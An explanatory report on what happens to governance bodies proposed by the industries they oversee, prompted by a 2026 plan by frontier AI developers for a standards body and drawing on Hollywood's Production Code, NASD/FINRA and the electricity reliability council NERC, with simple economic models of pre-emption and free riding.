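# What becomes of governance bodies proposed by the companies they would regulate

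## What these bodies are and why companies propose them

A company-proposed body is an organisation that oversees an industry or a single firm, and that the companies it oversees proposed, founded or shaped from the start. These bodies put age ratings on films and video games, discipline stockbrokers and rule on deleted social media posts. They tend to appear when an industry faces public alarm or the prospect of a new law. Hollywood's studios founded one in the 1920s. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on another, modelled on the US regulator for brokers and investment firms (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). All three are frontier AI developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general AI models. By the end of that month the project was named the Standards Authority for Frontier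 AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

### Three kinds of body

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that an industry runs and pays for, and that writes and enforces rules for its members. One example is the Entertainment Software Rating Board, through which the US games industry rates its own products. The term has a narrower meaning in US securities law. The rules of a securities SRO become legally enforceable, under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to *An Expert's Take on Self-Regulatory Organization Rulemaking* from DTCC, a company that clears and settles securities trades. The example the AI companies have in mind is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. Under the statute, which OpenJurist's *15 USC 78s* reproduces, the SEC approves or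 disapproves proposed rule changes, and must approve any that it finds consistent with securities law. A supervised SRO is one of this kind, whose rules bind by law and whose actions a government agency can approve, change or overturn.

In a multistakeholder partnership, companies hold seats alongside outside groups such as charities, unions or academics. In the Fair Labor Association, for example, clothing brands sit with universities and labour-rights groups. MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that spent a decade studying these partnerships, counts at least 40 that set international standards related to human rights, and more than 10,000 companies take part in them. The partnerships arose in the 1990s and 2000s, after exposés of sweatshops and deforestation in countries whose governments could not or would not act.

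A company-funded oversight board is a panel of outsiders that one company creates and pays to judge or advise on its decisions. The best-known is Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta set up an irrevocable trust for the board in 2019 and cannot remove its members, according to the Oversight Board's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

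The Oversight Board describes its rulings on individual cases as binding unless carrying them out could break the law. Its broader recommendations are only advice. In a stricter sense, a rule is binding when breaking it brings a penalty that a company cannot escape by ignoring or leaving the body. That penalty can come from law, a contract or loss of access to the market. Meta's commitment is looser because the company decides whether to keep funding the Board. Social Media Today, citing Reuters, reported that Meta had considered abandoning the Board before granting it another $13 million.

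### Five fates

Over the years a company-proposed body meets one of five fates:

- It gains legal force, because the state requires companies to join it or to follow its rules.
- A contract or a gatekeeper enforces its rules. A gatekeeper is a party such as a retailer, insurer, cinema chain or cloud provider that can shut a rule-breaker out of the market.
- It survives but stays voluntary.
- A public regulator replaces it.
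- It dissolves.

A body is binding only if law, contract or a gatekeeper makes it so, and the status of a body or its rules can change. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, describes several such cases in *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015). The US toy industry's trade association wrote a safety standard in 1976. Congress later endorsed it, and the consumer safety regulator made it mandatory. Some countries will not license a financial firm unless it joins a complaints scheme. British payday lenders adopted voluntary standards in 2012, but a government survey the next year found that they did not fully comply.

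Co-regulation falls between a private code and a statute. Industry writes a code, and a public authority approves or enforces it. In Australian telecoms, for example, the companies' trade association drafts the codes, consults consumer representatives as the law requires, and registers the codes with the communications regulator. These cases show what can happen, but not how often. Most of the OECD's 23 case studies lack independent evaluation, and they leave out areas where self-regulation has not worked.

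### Heading off a law

The most common motive is a credible threat that government will regulate if the industry does not. The OECD found that self-regulation had frequently begun in response to such a threat, since companies expect their own rules to be cheaper and more flexible, and expect more say over monitoring. An Australian government taskforce, in the Australian Treasury's *Approaches to promoting and coordinating industry self-regulation*, gave only two reasons: to boost sales by reassuring customers, or to head off regulation.

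The OECD study gives an example of this exchange. In 2010 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed a rule against "bill shock", the unexpectedly large mobile phone bill. The wireless industry's trade group revised its code in 2011 so that customers would get free usage alerts. The Commission then put its rule on hold but kept the right to return to it if companies broke the code.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) built an economic model of this kind of bargain in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Consumers would like a stricter rule, but organising and lobbying for one is costly. Firms can restrain themselves beforehand, and consumers then decide whether a campaign is still worthwhile. In simplified form, let V be the value to consumers of the law they could win, K the cost of campaigning for it, and S the value to them of the voluntary restraint. Consumers stay out of politics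 when S is at least V − K. Firms can therefore avoid the law by offering restraint that is worth less to consumers than the law, as long as the difference is no more than K.

Maxwell and colleagues treat this as a variation on the way an established firm keeps a competitor out of its market. The established firm invests in ways that would make entering unprofitable for the competitor. Firms facing a political campaign instead invest in restraint that leaves consumers better off, even if the consumers do campaign.

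On this logic a pre-emptive body need not be a sham, because consumers get some protection and save the cost of the campaign, K. But they also get less protection than the law would have given them, and the shortfall can be as large as K, so the harder it is for the public to organise, the weaker the body that will satisfy them. As evidence, Maxwell and colleagues found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals as the threat of regulation grew. They measured that threat indirectly, by growth in the membership of conservation groups, which may also lead to more boycotts and local protests.

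In an invented example of the same calculation from the companies' side, ten equal firms face a law that would cost them 100 in total. They can set up a body that costs them 15 and makes the law less likely.

| | Chance of the law | Expected cost of the law | Cost of the body | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threat, no body | 40% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| High threat, with the body | 10% | 10 | 15 | 25 |
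| Faded threat, no body | 10% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Faded threat, with the body | 5% | 5 | 15 | 20 |

While the threat of a law is high, the body cuts the firms' expected cost from 40 to 25, so they propose it. Once the threat has faded, their expected cost is 20 with the body and 10 without it, so they close it, even if its inspectors are as good as before. In general, firms benefit from the body only if the fall in the chance of the law, multiplied by the cost of the law, exceeds the cost of the body. Here, the body must reduce that chance by more than 15 percentage points.

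All this assumes that a voluntary scheme makes a law less likely, but experiments have given mixed results. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes reduced demand for strict regulation in all three groups, most strongly when every company in the industry took part. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans and found little evidence of such a reduction. Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no statistically significant effect on support for bottle-deposit laws. Walmart's efforts to protect bees from certain insecticides raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. Kim and colleagues found signs of two opposing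 effects. People who read about Walmart thought the company less likely to resist a law, which was associated with more support for regulation, but they also thought the problem was closer to being solved, which was associated with less. When Kim and colleagues repeated the earlier test of an industry-wide programme, they found no effect in the full sample and a reduction of under 2 points among people who passed a manipulation check.

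Kim and colleagues surveyed only the general public, and they say little can be learned from their results about companies that lobby regulators directly or about how activists choose targets. If pre-emption works, it is more likely to work on officials and organised campaigners than on public opinion. The bill-shock case fits this, since an agency backed down.

### A shared reputation and the firm that quits

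Companies also set up these bodies because outsiders judge them together. Lenox (2003) explains in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that the public cannot easily tell a careful chemical plant from a careless one, so one company's accident brings protests and new rules on all of them. Every company benefits from the industry's reputation, but none has enough reason to maintain it alone. Research by Andrew King and Michael Barnett, described in the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, found that after an accident at one chemical company, shares in companies with related operations also fell. Those losses became much smaller after the industry launched a joint safety programme, Responsible Care. King found in other work that membership had not made companies perform better, so investors may have given the programme more credit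 than it had earned.

A good reputation or a legislature that leaves the industry alone benefits every firm, whether or not it belongs to the body. Firms can therefore free ride, which means enjoying these benefits without paying the body's costs or keeping its rules. In the invented example, each of the ten firms pays 1.5 towards the body. Suppose one quits while the threat of the law is high, and its exit raises the chance of the law from 10% to 13%. The expected cost of the law to the industry rises by 3, but the firm that quit bears only a tenth of that, so it saves 1.5 and loses 0.3. The other nine bear the remaining 2.7, and each of them would also gain by quitting. If all ten leave, and each exit adds 3 points, the chance of the law returns to 40% and every firm expects to pay 4, compared with 2.5 if they had all stayed.

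A body without penalties therefore tends to unravel, even when all its members would be better off keeping it. In the example, a penalty of more than 1.2 for leaving would hold it together. But penalties are hard for a private body to impose. Lenox points out that antitrust law stops competitors from organising a boycott of another competitor, that fines are likely to raise antitrust concerns too, and that a member facing punishment can leave. A firm can also free-ride without quitting, by joining to deflect criticism and changing nothing. Lenox reports that dirtier chemical firms were generally more likely to join Responsible Care, which in its first decade let members monitor themselves and had no record of expelling anyone.

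These bodies tend to unravel, but there are two exceptions. The first is when some firms have more to lose than others. If one of the ten would bear 60 of the law's cost of 100 while still paying 1.5 to the body, leaving would cost it 1.8 and save it only 1.5, so it would stay. Lenox and King likewise found that enough firms may carry on an effort even when each would gain by defecting. The second exception depends on how governments respond to a gap in membership. In an earlier version of their paper, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) found that voluntary programmes reduced the demand for regulation only when nearly all companies joined. Suppose a single exit brought back the full 40% chance of the law. The firm that left would lose 3 to save 1.5, so no firm would want to go first. If one did leave, the body would fall apart quickly, because the remaining members would be paying for protection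 they no longer had.

### Problems that no firm can fix alone

Some bodies exist because their members share a real problem. The OECD cites spam as one abuse that businesses successfully tackled together. Safety can also be a shared problem. A firm that spends more on safety than its competitors loses business to cheaper rivals unless customers reward the spending. Each firm might be willing to spend the money if the others did too, and a body can give them that assurance, provided it can detect and punish members that break their word.

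Outsiders have trouble telling this motive from pre-emption because companies use the same language to announce both. The difference shows once the threat of law fades. In the invented example, if the body also saved its members 12 in accidents and lawsuits, the firms would still keep it then, because its net cost would be 20 less 12, or 8, which is below the 10 they would expect to pay without it.

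### Rivals' costs and capture

Companies may also welcome rules that burden their competitors more. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for a large firm as for a small one, so it is a lighter burden for the large firm. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large, established drug companies can bear the cost of proving that new medicines are safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the US banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close. Private bodies can have the same effect. The OECD warns of accreditation schemes that discriminate against certain businesses, and of schemes that favour the few companies that dominate their governance.

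The classic statement of the suspicion is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that regulation is normally "acquired by the industry", and that its design and daily operation mainly serve the companies under it. Only the state can coerce, and Stigler listed four favours that industries ask of it: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. Cash is often less attractive than it looks because newcomers arrive to share it, whereas control over entry keeps them out. Stigler noted that the board regulating US airlines had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938.

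He also tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Railways lost the most business to lorries on short hauls, so they had the most reason to want tight limits in states where the average rail journey was short. Limits were tighter in those states, and looser where farmers owned many lorries and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled lorries.

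Stigler's article has since become the standard reference for regulatory capture, the control of a regulator by the interests it is meant to restrain. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase there. His famous line also claims too much, as a ProMarket essay observed fifty years later. Peltzman's milder position, that a rule can do some good for health or safety and still protect large companies from small ones, is easier to defend.

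To capture a public regulator, an industry must win over officials who do not work for it. The members of a company-proposed body control it from the start, because they write its rules, set its budget and choose its first directors, so the harder task is to loosen their hold. Stigler's account suggests why they might prefer this arrangement. He noted that going to the state has drawbacks for an industry: small firms gain more influence than their market share would give them, official procedure is slow, and powerful outsiders get a say. A purely private body can avoid most of these drawbacks, but it cannot coerce its members, so any of them can leave. A supervised SRO restores the power to coerce but lets the government and other outsiders back in.

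## Film censorship and stockbroking, 1922 to 2026

Hollywood's studios founded their trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America (MPPDA), in March 1922, but it had no real power to stop a film until 1934. That power was weakening two decades later. The US stockbrokers' association, by contrast, got its authority from a 1938 statute, and its successor, FINRA, still disciplines brokers.

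### The Production Code

The studios acted under threat of legislation. In 1915 the Supreme Court had ruled, in a case about Ohio's film censors, that showing films was a business not protected by free-speech guarantees, so a state could ban or cut any film before it opened. New York created a censorship board in 1921, and lawmakers in many other states proposed their own. The manslaughter trials of the comedian Roscoe Arbuckle, whom a jury acquitted only at the third, added to the pressure.

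The studios hired Will Hays, the Postmaster General, to run the MPPDA. In November 1922 Massachusetts voters rejected a film censorship law by more than two to one, after Hays campaigned against it. His rules for the studios had less effect. In 1927 his office listed eleven subjects that films should avoid and about two dozen that needed care. Martin Quigley, a Catholic trade publisher, and Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest, drafted a fuller set of rules, the Production Code, which the studios adopted in March 1930. The Code barred films from making crime or adultery look attractive and restricted dancing, dress and swearing.

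Studios sent their scripts to Hays's staff but could appeal the staff's objections to a jury of producers from other studios. Each juror knew that one of his own films might come up next, and the juries generally sided with the producer. Ticket sales were falling in the Depression, and a studio that kept to the Code while its competitors filmed gangsters and Mae West stood to lose money. This was a free-riding problem, and for four years the studios largely ignored the rules they had adopted.

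In 1934 millions of people signed a pledge by the Catholic bishops' new Legion of Decency to stay away from indecent films, and the cardinal in Philadelphia told Catholics to avoid cinemas altogether. Under this pressure, the MPPDA set up an enforcement office that summer, the Production Code Administration, under a Catholic journalist, Joseph Breen. From July no member could release or show a film without the office's seal, and a member that did so faced a fine of $25,000. Appeals, which had gone to fellow producers in Hollywood, now went to the association's directors in New York, who answered to banks and shareholders.

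The fine applied only to members, but non-members also needed access to the members' cinemas. Five member companies, Paramount, Loew's (which owned MGM), Fox, Warner and RKO, ran cinema chains. The Supreme Court later found that in 1945 they had interests in only about 17% of US cinemas (3,137 of 18,076), but in at least 70% of the first-run cinemas in cities of more than 100,000 people. An independent producer who had never joined the MPPDA therefore needed the seal as well, and a studio could not escape the Code by leaving. The members' control of these cinemas made the Code binding without any statute. Breen's staff read scripts before filming began and asked for changes while they were still cheap. They enforced everything in the Code, including its ban on romance between black and white characters.

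The cinema chains that made the Code effective also let the five companies squeeze out competitors, and the Justice Department sued the companies in 1938. In *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948) the Supreme Court upheld most of the findings against them, and over the next decade they gave up their cinemas. In *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952) the Court also removed most of the threat of government censorship. New York had withdrawn the licence of a short Italian film, *The Miracle*, as "sacrilegious". The Court ruled that the First Amendment protects films, which left censors only narrow grounds for a ban.

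Otto Preminger's comedy *The Moon Is Blue* (1953) benefited from both rulings. Breen refused it a seal, United Artists released it anyway, and enough cinemas showed it to make it a success. Kansas censors banned it, and the Supreme Court overturned the ban in 1955. That year United Artists left the association rather than hold back another Preminger film, *The Man with the Golden Arm*, which broke the Code's rule against showing drug use. The association relaxed that rule a year later. Because the two rulings came so close together, the film case cannot show which loss hurt the Code more.

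In November 1968 the association, by then called the Motion Picture Association of America, replaced the Code with age ratings. That April, the Supreme Court had held that states could keep from children material that adults were free to buy, which created a new threat of legislation. Ratings addressed this threat and let the studios make almost any film they liked. Cinema owners agreed to turn children away from restricted films, but studios could release films without a rating, so the association continued without the power to forbid them.

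### From a bankers' code to the NASD

Stockbrokers had regulated themselves for much longer. The New York Stock Exchange originated in a 1792 agreement among brokers, according to *Smith v. SEC* (2026), a Sixth Circuit appeals court decision about FINRA's powers. Members agreed by contract to accept an exchange's discipline. Brokers who disliked the rules traded elsewhere, in coffeehouses and on the street, so the exchanges never regulated most dealing outside their halls.

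The first attempt to cover these dealers came under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, a New Deal law that let industries write codes of fair competition, which became enforceable once the president approved them. Investment bankers wrote one, and President Roosevelt approved it that November. It lost its legal force in May 1935, when the Supreme Court struck down the code system in *Schechter Poultry*, partly because Congress had handed over lawmaking power without setting adequate limits. Some of the bankers kept a voluntary committee going and worked with the SEC on a replacement.

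The Maloney Act of 1938 let associations of securities dealers register with the SEC, write rules and discipline their members. Dealers formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) in 1939, and it remained the only association of its kind until FINRA succeeded it. Membership was legally voluntary, but the Act let the NASD bar its members from giving outside firms better terms than they gave the general public. Firms that stayed out therefore lost the trade discounts on which much of the business depended. Antitrust law would normally forbid dealers to shut out competitors in this way.

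William O. Douglas, the SEC's chairman at the time, wrote the *Paramount* opinion ten years later as a Supreme Court justice. He wanted the exchanges to lead while the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", in a passage that the Cato Institute quotes. The Maloney Act applied the same idea to dealers outside the exchanges. Unlike the threat of law facing the studios, this one could not fade, because the agency that would carry it out already existed and had a standing duty to watch the industry.

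In 1975, after gaps in the private bodies' performance, Congress gave the SEC more power to review their discipline and change their rules. Brokers could still stay out of the NASD, and since the mid-1960s the SEC had directly regulated those who did. In 1983 Congress required brokers to join a registered association or exchange. In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

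### How FINRA works

FINRA is the only association with which a brokerage firm can register, as Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, which proposes the same model for AI. It has more than 3,000 member firms, and the people who sell securities for them must register and pass its examinations. Eric Smith controlled a member firm through a holding company and refused to register. In *Smith*, the Sixth Circuit held that FINRA could discipline him anyway, because the statute covers anyone who directly or indirectly controls a member.

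FINRA is a private non-profit corporation. The government does not choose its leaders, though the SEC sets requirements for the board's make-up. Under FINRA's by-laws, governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from within it. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from large firms, one from a mid-sized firm and three from small ones. The board appoints the public governors.

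FINRA's staff and committees draft a rule, the board approves it, and FINRA often asks firms for comments before filing it with the SEC. The SEC then publishes the proposal for comment. It has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or open proceedings, and with extensions it can take up to 240 days. If it misses the final deadline, the rule counts as approved. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

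**How a case runs.** A contested case can pass through six stages:

1. FINRA's examiners inspect member firms and follow up complaints. In Smith's case, a routine examination and investors' complaints brought to light bond sales that he had promoted with false or misleading statements.
2. The Department of Enforcement files charges, unless the firm or broker settles first.
3. A three-member panel hears the case. A hearing officer employed by FINRA normally sits with two people from the industry. FINRA draws panellists from its own advisory committees, and federal agencies do not typically borrow officials from other departments in this way, according to *The Dynamics of Self Regulatory Adjudication* (2025). The panel can fine, suspend or permanently bar a broker, and can order repayment to customers.
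4. The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which usually puts the penalty on hold.
5. The SEC can confirm, change or cancel the result. An appeal to the SEC does not put the discipline on hold unless the SEC so orders.
6. A federal appeals court can review the SEC's decision, but it must accept the SEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

FINRA cannot sue to collect an unpaid fine and relies on the SEC to enforce its penalties in court. It needs the courts less when it bars someone, because no member firm may then employ that person.

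Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's, according to Thomas. FINRA also keeps the fines it collects, which critics see as a conflict of interest.

The case of Frank Black, a North Carolina broker, shows how long the process can take. *Black v. SEC* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina, gives the chronology. FINRA brought charges in September 2015. Its panel fined Black $243,000 and barred him for life, and the Council cut the fines to $146,000. Black appealed to the SEC in May 2019 and remained barred for more than four and a half years while he waited for a decision. In December 2023, weeks after Black sued in federal court, the SEC lifted the bar and cut the fine to $73,500. It sent back the charges of false testimony and fabricated documents because FINRA had handed over notes too late, and FINRA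 dropped those charges in June 2025. The SEC's review clearly changed the outcome, but it came too slowly to spare Black years out of work as a broker.

### The Nasdaq dealers

The NASD's worst failure concerned Nasdaq, the stock market it had launched in 1971 and owned. The NASD also policed the dealers who traded there. Each dealer quoted a price for buying a share and a higher price for selling it, and kept the difference, called the spread. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. If every dealer quoted only in quarters, the spread could never fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth.

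In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz used ordinary price records to examine 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth. Trading volume and the other factors that normally affect spreads could not explain this, and Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were colluding tacitly.

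Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. In a companion paper with Jeffrey Harris, Christie and Schultz showed that dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began using odd eighths on 27 May, and that average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Dealers in Intel and Apple followed on the next trading day. Other economists, including the Nobel laureate Merton Miller, argued that prices cluster on round numbers in many markets without any agreement. Such clustering may explain part of the original pattern, but it does not easily explain why nearly all the dealers in a stock changed their habits at the same time.

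The SEC's investigators had access to traders' recorded telephone calls. In August 1996 the SEC reported that dealers had followed a common pricing convention and had harassed those who broke it. It also found that the NASD had evidence of this and failed to act. In effect the dealers had captured the NASD, their own regulator, and used it against smaller competitors. The NASD put great effort into disciplining firms that used its automatic system for small orders, because their fast trades cost the dealers money.

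The SEC censured the NASD and required it to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. The NASD separated its regulatory arm from the Nasdaq market and gave public members a majority on its boards. New SEC rules in 1997 let ordinary investors' orders compete with the dealers' quotes, and spreads fell sharply again. In a separate case the Justice Department made 24 dealer firms agree to monitor their traders' calls. Investors who sued the dealers won settlements of about $1 billion. The NASD began selling its stake in Nasdaq in 2000.

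The SEC's powers made these reforms possible, but its supervision had missed the problem, which two academics found in data that the NASD had held all along. FINRA's oversight also has a gap, since it has no authority over investment advisers. Bernard Madoff, once Nasdaq's chairman, ran a FINRA member firm while conducting the largest known Ponzi scheme through an advisory business. The scheme collapsed in December 2008, and FINRA later opened a whistleblower office. Thomas notes that the SEC has repeatedly compared self-regulation with other designs and judged that its expertise and low cost outweigh the risk of capture. The SEC has a stake in this judgment, since it would have to do much of FINRA's work if FINRA did not exist.

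### The challenge in the courts

Since 2022 brokers facing discipline have challenged FINRA's constitutionality. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains their argument in *FINRA Under Fire*. If FINRA is private, Congress has given government power to a private company without enough oversight, which the "private nondelegation" doctrine forbids. If FINRA is part of the government, its hearing officers hold public office without a valid appointment. Brokers also claim a right to a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court held that the SEC cannot impose fines for securities fraud through in-house judges, because the accused is entitled to a jury trial.

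The main test has come from Alpine Securities, a Salt Lake City firm. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged unfair prices. The panel ordered the firm to repay more than $2.3 million and stop the conduct, and imposed a permanent bar, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. A year later, while Alpine's appeal was pending, FINRA alleged more than 35,000 breaches of the order and opened a fast-track case to expel the firm. Expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it.

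In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC reviewed the decision. The judges agreed on that point but split 2–1 on FINRA's wider authority, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) reported. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the whole fast-track case. The majority left the larger questions open and noted that FINRA was enforcing only its own rules against Alpine, not federal law. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, and FINRA changed its rules so that fast-track expulsions wait for SEC review.

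The rest of the case went back to Judge Beryl Howell, who dismissed it on 23 April 2026. She held that FINRA is a private body and that the SEC has enough control over it to satisfy the Constitution. She had no jurisdiction over the jury-trial claim, which belongs in an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal. In Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*, a lawyer who represents brokers in other cases called SEC review "symbolic at best" because the SEC works from a record that FINRA has compiled. In the *Black* case, however, the SEC threw out the most serious findings because FINRA had mishandled evidence, which partly answers this objection.

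FINRA's defence depends on its being both private and subject to SEC control. According to Carlton Fields' *FINRA's Sky Isn't Falling Just Yet*, a Washington judge in an earlier case treated it as private because public officials do not appoint its board, it raises its own money and no agency compels it to act. But it escapes the nondelegation objection only because the SEC can overrule it. The Cato Institute argues that each tightening of SEC control brings back the approvals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

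The jury-trial argument may prove harder to answer. In *Smith*, FINRA had enforced federal anti-fraud law, and the SEC had upheld an order to repay $130,000. The Sixth Circuit ruled against Smith because he had not raised the jury issue before the SEC. Two of the three judges added that he might well have won on that issue. Their remarks do not bind other courts, and the third judge thought they should not have made them.

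One of the two, Judge Eric Murphy, went further in a separate opinion. The SEC and FINRA defend in-house discipline by pointing to the voluntary exchanges of the 1790s, whose members agreed to be judged by their peers. Murphy observed that brokers have had no such choice since 1983, and asked whether Congress may make people give up a jury as a condition of working in an industry. The 1983 requirement to join the NASD ended free riding on its rules, but it also weakened the claim that members consent to them.

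Two FINRA members, Boustead Securities and Sutter Securities, also sued FINRA in Delaware on 1 April 2026, according to InvestmentNews in *Broker-dealers sue FINRA, claim enforcement powers violate the Constitution* (2026). They allege that FINRA's public accusations alone cost them business before any hearing, including the loss of the firm that settled Sutter's trades. In Black's case, the North Carolina court ruled in March 2026 that it no longer had jurisdiction. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents Black, describes this as a win on every substantive point in *Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing* (2026), but a court without jurisdiction cannot decide such points. Black's petition is now before another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit.

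The D.C. Circuit also has a new case about FINRA's hearing officers, *Kielczewski v. SEC*, in which the Washington Legal Foundation filed a brief against FINRA in July 2026. In a separate dispute, a panel of the same court found that the SEC was wrong to give only a "boilerplate" reason for refusing a broker's request to abolish FINRA's arbitration rules, according to Mealey's *D.C. Panel Says SEC Must Better Explain Denial Of FINRA Rulemaking Petition* (2026). By August 2026 no appeals court had struck down FINRA's structure as a whole. The one firm limit the courts had placed on its power was that it could not expel a member before the SEC reviewed the case.

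## Electricity, nuclear power and auditing after disasters, 1965 to 2026

American electricity companies, nuclear operators and accountants each set up their own overseer after failures that damaged the whole industry's reputation. The electricity companies founded their council in 1968, and since 2007 federal law has backed its standards with fines. The nuclear operators founded their institute in 1979, and it remains private and cannot fine anyone. The accountants' board lasted from 1977 to 2002, when its own members closed it and Congress created a regulator to replace it.

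### Thirty-five years of voluntary grid standards

On 9 November 1965 a badly set relay at a hydroelectric station in Ontario disconnected a power line. Neighbouring lines overloaded in turn, and about 30 million people in Ontario and the north-eastern United States lost power. The Federal Power Commission, which then regulated interstate electricity, asked Congress for authority over reliability. The utilities preferred to organise themselves, and on 1 June 1968 they formed the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC).

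NERC wrote voluntary criteria for how its members ran the grid. First and Faugust (2025), in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, write that this system relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. Both are lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which took over from the Federal Power Commission in 1977. Relying on self-interest was reasonable because neighbouring utilities share one network, and a fault on one company's lines can black out the next. But sharing a network also encourages free riding, because a utility that cuts back on trimming trees keeps all the savings while its neighbours bear part of the risk.

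New York City lost power in July 1977, and Congress responded by letting the federal government propose voluntary standards. No official ever used that authority, according to NERC's chronology of its standards.

In the 1990s Congress and FERC opened the electricity business to competition, which strained the arrangement further. A NERC-appointed panel concluded in December 1997 that the standards had to become mandatory, and it wanted an independent board and federal oversight. NERC borrowed heavily from the model of the NASD and the SEC. It then helped write the bill that would put it under FERC's control, and its board approved the wording in February 1999. The supporters included the investor-owned utilities' trade association, publicly owned utilities, large industrial customers and the energy trader Enron.

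NERC asked for a government supervisor, which is unusual for a body proposed by companies. The careful utilities had the most to gain, since they were already paying to meet standards that others could ignore. Several bills in Congress used NERC's wording, but none became law. The drafters had argued most over how to divide authority between the states and the federal government.

### The August 2003 blackout

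On 14 August 2003 the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and the operators did not realise it for over an hour. During that time three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees that it had let grow too tall. Shortly after four o'clock the outages spread across the region. More than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada lost power, at a cost of about $10 billion.

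After the blackout, NERC's president, Michehl Gent, said that either someone had broken the rules or the rules were wrong, as quoted in ENR's *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why*. The US-Canadian task force that investigated found that companies had broken them. FirstEnergy's operators had violated NERC's policies by failing to return the system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing a major line and by failing to warn neighbouring systems. These violations contributed directly to the blackout, but NERC had no power to fine anyone for them.

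The task force also called the causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004). In *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, NERC's own investigators traced the same problems back to the 1965 and 1996 failures: lines touching trees, poorly trained operators, and control rooms where staff could not see what was happening on the system. The industry had known about these problems for decades, and voluntary standards had not fixed them.

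The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory. It also wanted NERC's funding to be independent of the companies it oversaw. In August 2005 Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which adopted NERC's wording almost unchanged. The plan was already six years old, but it had lacked the votes to pass before the blackout.

FERC certified NERC, by then renamed the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, as the national standard-setter in 2006 and approved its first 83 mandatory standards in March 2007. From 18 June, companies that broke them could be fined up to $1 million a day, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4*.

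### How a grid standard is made and enforced

NERC's 2026 rules for data centres are the fastest example of the process. Data centres can switch to their own backup power within moments when grid voltage dips. In July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia drawing about 1,500 megawatts did so at once, which left the grid with a sudden surplus of power.

1. NERC or an outside party proposes a standard, or FERC orders NERC to produce one. In July 2026 FERC ordered standards for data centres and other large computing loads, as Patel (2026), in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, reported.
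2. A drafting team, made up largely of industry engineers, writes the text, and NERC publishes it for comment.
3. Companies vote in groups, such as transmission owners, generators and large customers. A draft needs a two-thirds majority after weighting by group. The data-centre standards passed their final ballot by mid-October. They would apply to computing loads of 50 megawatts or more that connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or above, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*.
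4. NERC's independent board adopts the standard and files it with FERC. NERC filed the data-centre proposal in November, as Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reported.
5. FERC approves the standard if it is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". Otherwise it sends the standard back. The law requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but FERC may not defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition.

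FERC cannot write the text itself. It can only name a problem, set a deadline and tell NERC to solve it, but its instructions can be very detailed. A 2023 order about wind farms, solar farms and batteries contained more than sixty directives.

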